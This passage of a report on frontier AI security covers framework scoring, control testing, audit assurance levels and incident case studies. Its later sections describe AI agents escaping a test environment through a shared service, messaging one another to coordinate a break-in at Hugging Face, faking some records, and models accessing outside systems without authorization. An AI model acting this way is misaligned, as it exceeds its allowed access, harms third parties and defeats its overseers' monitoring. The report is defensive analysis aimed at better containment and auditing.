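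The Commission's AI Office receives each signatory's framework without redactions, while the public may get only a summary. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models and asked developers about their security practices. The Commission can use such requests to learn details that a public framework omits, but the answers may stay confidential.

### How twelve published frameworks scored

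*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study cited earlier, scores the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. SaferAI drew its criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. Companies in those industries look for hazards, decide how much risk to accept, reduce the risk to that level, and make particular people responsible for the results. The study therefore has four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

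The researchers divided these into 65 criteria, each with a checklist. They gave each company one of seven scores, from 0 to 100 percent, on each criterion, for a total of 780 scores. A firm commitment earned a higher score than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency.

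In the latest version, finished in 2026, the median company scores 18 percent overall. Anthropic scores highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

These scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company meets yet. They therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best score on every criterion. This ceiling is 54 percent, three times the median. For example, G42, an Emirati company, scores 90 percent for describing how strong its security must be at each level of capability, but 0 for doing so in measurable terms. Google DeepMind scores 75 and 50 percent on the same criteria, which have equal weight. The ceiling for these two criteria is therefore the average of 90 and 50, or 70 percent, while the best real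 company averages 63.

The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20 percent and the ceiling is 75 percent. G42 has a management risk committee, OpenAI and Naver give their boards a formal role in overseeing risk, and Anthropic has an executive who oversees its policy, but no company has all three. Other industries have used similar arrangements for decades, so the researchers suggest that AI companies mainly need to adopt existing practices. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39 percent, and some of the necessary methods may not have been invented yet.

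The ceiling is good evidence that companies could write better frameworks, but weaker evidence that they could all carry out the best practices, because the companies that promise the most may face the least pressure to deliver. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers count as the frontier.

### The security scores

The overall scores reveal very little about security. Two groups of criteria deal with it directly. The first covers how strong a company says its security must be, and the second covers which measures it will use and how it knows they are enough. (The study calls these "containment", by which it means protecting the model weights, not keeping a model inside a test environment.) Multiplying out the study's scoring weights gives the two groups about 1.7 and 4.4 percent of the total, so a company could score 0 on both and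 still get almost 94 percent overall.

The table puts the two security scores beside METR's survey, which records whether each policy addresses the security of weights.

| Company | METR: addresses weight security | Strength required | Measures and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | 25% | 74% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 25% | 49% |
| Anthropic | Yes | 30% | 40% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5% | 40% |
| G42 | Yes | 45% | 34% |
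| NVIDIA | Yes | 13% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 63% | 25% |
| Cohere | Yes | 13% | 19% |
| Meta | Yes | 38% | 10% |
| Magic | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| xAI | Yes | 13% | 0% |
| Naver | No | 5% | 0% |

METR counts 11 of the 12 policies as addressing weight security, and those 11 companies' measures score from 0 to 74 percent. xAI's score is the 0, because its framework states only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR's yes-or-no record has the same weakness as the coverage counts described earlier, since one vague sentence is enough for a yes. The record still helps identify policies that omit a topic, and its excerpts let readers compare the companies' wording.

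To do a gap analysis, a reviewer needs to know a company's security target and the controls it would use to meet it, but the companies with the clearest targets don't describe their controls most clearly. Google DeepMind refers to RAND's security levels and gives reasons for its choices, but describes few of the controls it would use to reach those levels. Amazon spends nearly three pages on its security infrastructure and names its encryption standards, but is much less clear about how strong the resulting security has to be.

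Companies offer even less proof that their measures are strong enough. Amazon scores highest, at 50 percent, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its controls. Eight of the 12 companies score 10 percent or less. No company scores above 25 percent for having outsiders verify that its measures are strong enough.

Small differences in these scores don't mean much. How precisely a company describes its measures counts for 60 percent of the last column, so raising that rating one step, from "moderately" to "well" addressed, adds 15 points. A single more generous rating would put Anthropic or OpenAI ahead of Microsoft. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about such steps, and they publish their reasons for every score. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which ranks third overall, write its framework.

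The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a more recent scoring by the Future of Life Institute, covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts graded each company in six areas. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. But none of the index's 37 indicators is specifically about information security. The experts also chose how to weigh each piece of evidence, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't derive a security grade from the published ones.

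### What a low or high score can show

A company might score badly because its security is weak or because it keeps strong security secret. A vague framework should worry outsiders less if well-protected companies often publish vague frameworks too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers have weak security and that 80 percent of those publish vague frameworks. If 60 percent of the well-protected developers are equally vague, the chance that a vague developer has weak security is

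(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57 percent

That is barely above the 50 percent an outsider would assume without reading anything. If only 20 percent of the well-protected developers are vague, the chance rises to 80 percent.

Amazon describes its security in three pages, apparently without considering that much detail dangerous, which makes secrecy a less convincing reason for a developer to publish only a single sentence. But Amazon also sells cloud services and has to persuade customers that those services are secure. A developer that mainly sells access to a model may have less reason to publish that much detail, even if its security is just as good.

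A high score may overstate a company's security, because better writing alone can raise it. Changes in wording can also lower a score. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version said only that the company "may" give outside testers and government agencies fuller versions of its publications, and xAI's score fell. The study doesn't show whether xAI changed its practices or only the document, and it notes that a company could strengthen its security while simplifying what it publishes.

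Companies also break their commitments. According to the study, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Even a precise commitment that a company keeps can be inadequate.

The scores are therefore best used to measure what a company has publicly committed to. For that purpose, a low score is a fault whatever the company does in private, because customers and regulators can't hold it to a promise it never made. The researchers similarly argue that companies ought to document these practices publicly. An investor who wants to know whether a thief could get the weights will need other evidence.

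### Should developers publish the details?

SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. ZwillGen, a law firm, also lists public safety as a ground for redacting transparency documents. Each of these can be a good reason. An intelligence service planning a theft would benefit from knowing which supplier maintains a developer's locks or how much unusual traffic triggers an alert. A company also can't take back what it has published, even if a harmless detail later becomes useful to attackers.

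Cryptographers, however, have long followed a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. On this view, a control that works only while it is secret is weak, and a strong attacker will probably learn about it anyway from an employee or a contractor. The principle applies better to encryption than to buildings and people, though, because a developer can replace a stolen key in minutes but can't easily redesign a data center after its floor plan is published.

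The developer also initially decides what to redact, and it may be tempted to hide an embarrassing weakness along with a dangerous detail. Outsiders cannot tell whether a paragraph was removed for security reasons or to avoid criticism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that without independent audits, outsiders cannot distinguish a company with strong security and sparse documents from one with good documents and poor follow-through.

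Much of this dispute becomes easier to settle if it is about particular facts.

| Detail | Value to an outsider | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attacker the security should resist | Shows whether the target suits the model | Low, though a weak target may attract attention |
| Date and general result of the last outside test | Shows whether the company's claims are current | Low |
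| Number of people who can read the weights | Allows comparison between companies | Low without their names |
| Exact limit on outgoing data | Shows how long a theft would take | High: the thief can stay just below it |
| Unfixed gaps | Shows what the company has left to do | Very high |

Developers have little security reason to withhold the first three, but many frameworks omit them. OpenAI's framework, for example, doesn't name an attacker, although naming one would give an intelligence service almost no information it couldn't guess.

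The last two should go to someone who can keep them confidential. The EU code already works roughly this way, since the AI Office can read a framework that the public sees only in summary. But officials still have only the company's own account, and they need enough security expertise to notice what is missing from it. The public has to trust officials whose reasoning it may never see. A regulator could reduce that problem by publishing which parts of each framework it examined and whether it found them adequate, without repeating the details.

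## Testing whether controls exist and work

A published framework shows what a developer has promised, and a gap register shows what a reviewer believes is in place. To find out whether a control works, someone has to inspect it, ask about it or test it.

### Examine, interview and test

NIST SP 800-53A is the companion guide for checking the controls in SP 800-53. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of online notes on the guide, reproduces its definitions of three methods. Examining means reviewing or observing things such as documents, equipment and activities. Interviewing means discussing the control with people in the organization. Testing means running a mechanism or activity under set conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

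Suppose the reviewer at Example Labs, the invented developer, wants to check whether data leaving the training cluster is capped at the intended 1 megabyte per second.

| Method | What she does | What she finds | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads the policy, the network diagram and the equipment's settings | Every device in the diagram has the right cap | A connection that isn't in the diagram |
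| Interview | Asks the network engineers who changes the cap, and when | An administrator raised it for a large transfer in March and says he lowered it afterwards | Anything the engineers don't know, have forgotten or would rather not mention |
| Test | Sends a 600-megabyte dummy file to an outside address and times it | The transfer takes ten minutes, as it should | Routes she didn't try, and any change someone makes tomorrow |

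Each method can reveal errors in the others. The interview gives the assessor a reason to check the logs for the date when the cap went back down. If the dummy file had arrived in one minute, data would be moving through that route at ten times the permitted rate, whatever the settings showed.

She should test the people as well as the equipment, because an alert that nobody acts on would still pass a purely technical test. Example Labs wants its security team to get an alert whenever someone changes the cap, so she can have an administrator raise it without warning the team. She then records how long the team takes to notice and whether anyone lowers the cap again.

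The assessor also has to decide how much to check. NIST describes "basic" coverage as a representative sample and offers higher settings for wider coverage. Suppose data can leave the cluster through 40 gateways and two of them lack the cap. If the assessor tests five at random, she has a 24 percent chance of finding a faulty one. Testing 20 raises the chance to 76 percent. Because an intruder needs only one faulty gateway, the assessor should test all 40, which is easy to automate. The guide doesn't require this, and Pillitteri, who wrote it at NIST, says organizations can customize the procedures to suit their tolerance for risk.

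### What an attack exercise proves

In an adversary exercise, a team plays the attacker and pursues a goal, such as getting a dummy file out of the cluster, by any route the rules allow. This can reveal combinations of weaknesses that testing each control separately would miss.

A successful attack is strong evidence that at least one path was open on that date to a team with those skills. It doesn't show how many other paths exist, so closing that one doesn't make the cluster secure. If the company gave the team an employee's account to start from, the exercise tested only the controls inside the network.

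Failed attacks are weaker evidence, as with the quarterly tests discussed earlier, but they do set a limit. If n independent attempts all fail, then at 95 percent confidence they rule out only success rates above

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten failed attacks with no successes rule out success rates above about 26 percent, and a hundred rule out rates above about 3 percent. These limits apply only to attackers with the same skills, time and rules as the testing team.

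AI models can test a control far more times than people can. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes (isolated environments for running models) since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. But repeated attempts by one model aren't independent, because the model may overlook the same weakness every time.

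### Four levels of assurance for outside audits

A developer has reasons to be lenient when it tests its own controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to compare developers' practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole organization, including internal deployment and information security.

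The January 2026 proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Status in the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | The best of current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally |
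| AAL-2 | More confidential information; less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages risk more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access still; the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | How well the company manages the full range of its risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | That the company isn't hiding anything significant | Not yet feasible |

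An AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's own test results for the cap on outgoing data. An AAL-2 auditor might choose which gateways to test and question the engineers. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that the company hadn't tightened the cap just for the visit and wasn't hiding a second cluster. Records of how the company allocates its computing power, which Brundage and colleagues list as one kind of access, could help the auditor check for a hidden cluster.

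Audit findings go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. A finding that all 40 gateways have the cap would expire when someone installs a 41st. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties to developers, and they want standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor.

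Several authors work for organizations that assess or certify products, such as the safety testing company UL Solutions, and might benefit from a bigger market for audits. Their advice is still restrained, since they say half of their own scale isn't achievable yet.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, so it won't produce evidence about developers' controls before then. California's approach includes a registry of auditors, which can help people find an auditor but doesn't show how thoroughly each one tests.

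The White House accord has earlier dates but no penalties. Six companies signed the single-page document on September 29, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
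- an internal team that verifies the monitoring works and fixes problems
- outside auditors who assess whether the controls and the monitoring work
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

The administration met the signatories on December 3 to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date.

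A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has a standard to audit against. The company would also write that standard itself. The four layers, as Baker Botts describes them, concern model behavior and don't mention theft, so a company could comply with the accord and still protect its weights poorly.

### Whether audits mostly produce paperwork

A common objection to audits is that companies learn to satisfy the auditor instead of improving their security. They write policies, collect signatures and store screenshots, which leaves their staff less time to fix security problems. Brundage and colleagues list keeping audits from becoming "a checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges they identify.

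The best available evidence comes from other industries. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven US programs that enforce security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

They found that effective programs have four elements: an overseer with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Where any of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. Programs also gained legitimacy by consulting companies and fitting the requirements to each one's risk and capacity.

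The US program for high-risk chemical plants lost one element in July 2023, when Congress let its legal authority expire. The requirements were still on paper, but federal inspectors could no longer enforce them.

These findings partly support the objection. Audits belong to only one of the four elements, so an audit with vague requirements and no consequences may well produce little except paperwork. The evidence is also limited, because a program could get every company to adopt its measures and still not prevent many break-ins.

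One reply is to require results and then test for them. If a rule only requires developers to install equipment that limits outgoing data, they might offer a purchase order as proof. A limit of 100 gigabytes a day leaving the cluster by any route is much harder to satisfy with documents, because an auditor can try to send more. The strictest option that Mitch and colleagues propose for AI partly takes this approach. It combines specific rules with required outcomes, and verifies them through inspections and independent government attempts to break in.

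The researchers rate this option high for security and likely compliance, but it would place the heaviest burden on industry. They rate voluntary collaboration low for security and compliance, and an industry certification program a little higher. These ratings are their judgments, not measurements. The White House accord, which has outside auditors but no certificate or penalties, seems to fall between voluntary collaboration and certification.

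Testing results doesn't remove the problem completely. A company can fix problems just before an announced test, and some controls have no result that an auditor can measure quickly. For example, nobody can test whether background checks will stop a spy next year, so the auditor still has to read staff vetting files and ask questions.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report that August, OpenAI described which controls had failed.

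The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access isn't enough when models can reach shared services.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the same service also wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

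Other controls existed but didn't cover the tests. OpenAI had switched off the hacking filters used in its public products for the tests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It also monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but mainly in internal coding work rather than research such as this.

The most avoidable failure was in the response to warnings:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the service, and cases of forbidden internet access.
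- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- **July 5:** After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline and made repairs.
- **July 7:** The cybersecurity tests resumed.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
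- **July 19 and 20:** A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The test also had a defect. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A reviewer looking for security controls would probably not think to check whether a test's tasks can be solved.

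OpenAI has since removed the service from that research environment. It now requires high-risk model code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. It also now monitors models' reasoning during training and evaluation, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

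OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but its engineers made the estimate already knowing what to look for. An earlier page might not have helped much, since staff looked into the June alert and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule may therefore be the more important change, and a surprise drill would test whether staff follow it.

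### How much the outside investigation could establish

METR's investigation shows how scope and access limit what outsiders can conclude. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and read or analyzed about 1,300 records of agents' work. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigation's agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the planned repairs. It is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it isn't an audit of controls. OpenAI also set the period, June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period starting on July 7, and nearly all the records METR reviewed date from then or later.

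At first METR worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, and METR substantially expanded and revised its report. An auditor who relied only on the first set would have given a less complete account and might not have known it.

Agents had also faked part of some records, about 7 percent of them by METR's estimate, though only in small and obvious trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own monitors use. An auditor who examines logs should still get some from systems the agents can't alter.

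### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The six runs affected three organizations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had reached had noticed the access.

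A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environments, had left internet access open, so the models didn't have to break out to reach the internet. Because Anthropic had told the models they had no such access, they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

Examining documents and interviewing staff could easily have given the wrong answer here, because the instructions described a closed environment and neither company knew it was open. Someone could have tested this in minutes by trying to reach an outside address.

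Reading records of the runs was a much less efficient way to find the gap. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one of the six. Sampling only from the affected environments would have improved the odds, but the reviewer would have had to know which ones they were.

Anthropic had started a large security effort in April 2026 that included blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But the company says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those that contractors ran. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but for most, it only reviewed a sample of records afterwards.

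Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations while it made changes. A new monitor now blocks attempts to escape a test environment or use unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also moved its riskier internal tests to stronger sandboxes. It has asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to several practices:

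- running tests without internet access by default, and verifying this before every evaluation
- having the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test starts
- confirming that each task has a solution
- telling the model which systems and actions are off limits, as instructions and not as claims about the environment
- monitoring every run continuously and stopping it if the model goes beyond its task

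Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the July incidents because they happened in a contractor's environment. That is a fair description of its own network, but Anthropic chose the contractor and supplied models without their usual safeguards, so its gap analysis should have included the contractor's environment. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model alignment failure. In August, it broadened that account to include both an operational failure and two alignment problems.

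Blocking internet access is also not enough. In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. A connection test would have shown the access working as planned. The controls that mattered were clear limits on the task and a monitor that could stop the run.

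### Which check would have found the gaps

The last column of this table is inferred in hindsight. Nobody ran these checks on the two companies beforehand, and picking the right check is much easier once the answer is known.

| Gap | Type | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a shared service gave isolated tests an indirect way out | Weak | Attack: trace every path from a model under test to the internet |
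| OpenAI: agents using the service weren't separated | Absent | Layer: look for anything that supposedly isolated systems share |
| OpenAI: monitoring of models' reasoning didn't cover the tests | Not applied | Stage: ask at each stage which monitors are running |
| OpenAI: warnings didn't stop the tests | Weak | Function: check Respond, with a drill |
| Anthropic: internet access was open at a contractor | Misconfigured | Stage, with contractors included, followed by a connection test |
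| Anthropic: most evaluations had no live monitoring | Partly applied | Stage: ask at each stage which monitors are running |

The stage check appears most often because both companies had useful controls that they hadn't extended to testing. But a hurried stage check would have missed all of this, just as the 2023 trial on the White House commitments missed the containment of models during tests. The list of a generic frontier developer's safeguards has a similar gap, since its monitoring covers AI agents that work for staff but not models under test.

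The function check would have helped only if the reviewer looked beyond the table. OpenAI had monitoring tools and an on-call team, so the Detect and Respond rows would both have had entries, but the weakness was in how people decided to respond to alerts.

The attack check would have led the reviewer to ask whether OpenAI's test environment was isolated, but she could still have reached the wrong conclusion. If she had tried an ordinary internet connection, the network controls would have blocked it, and she might have marked the environment as isolated. Finding the indirect route would have taken a skilled attack exercise or a careful look at everything the shared service could reach. At Anthropic's contractor, the same connection test would have been enough to find the problem.
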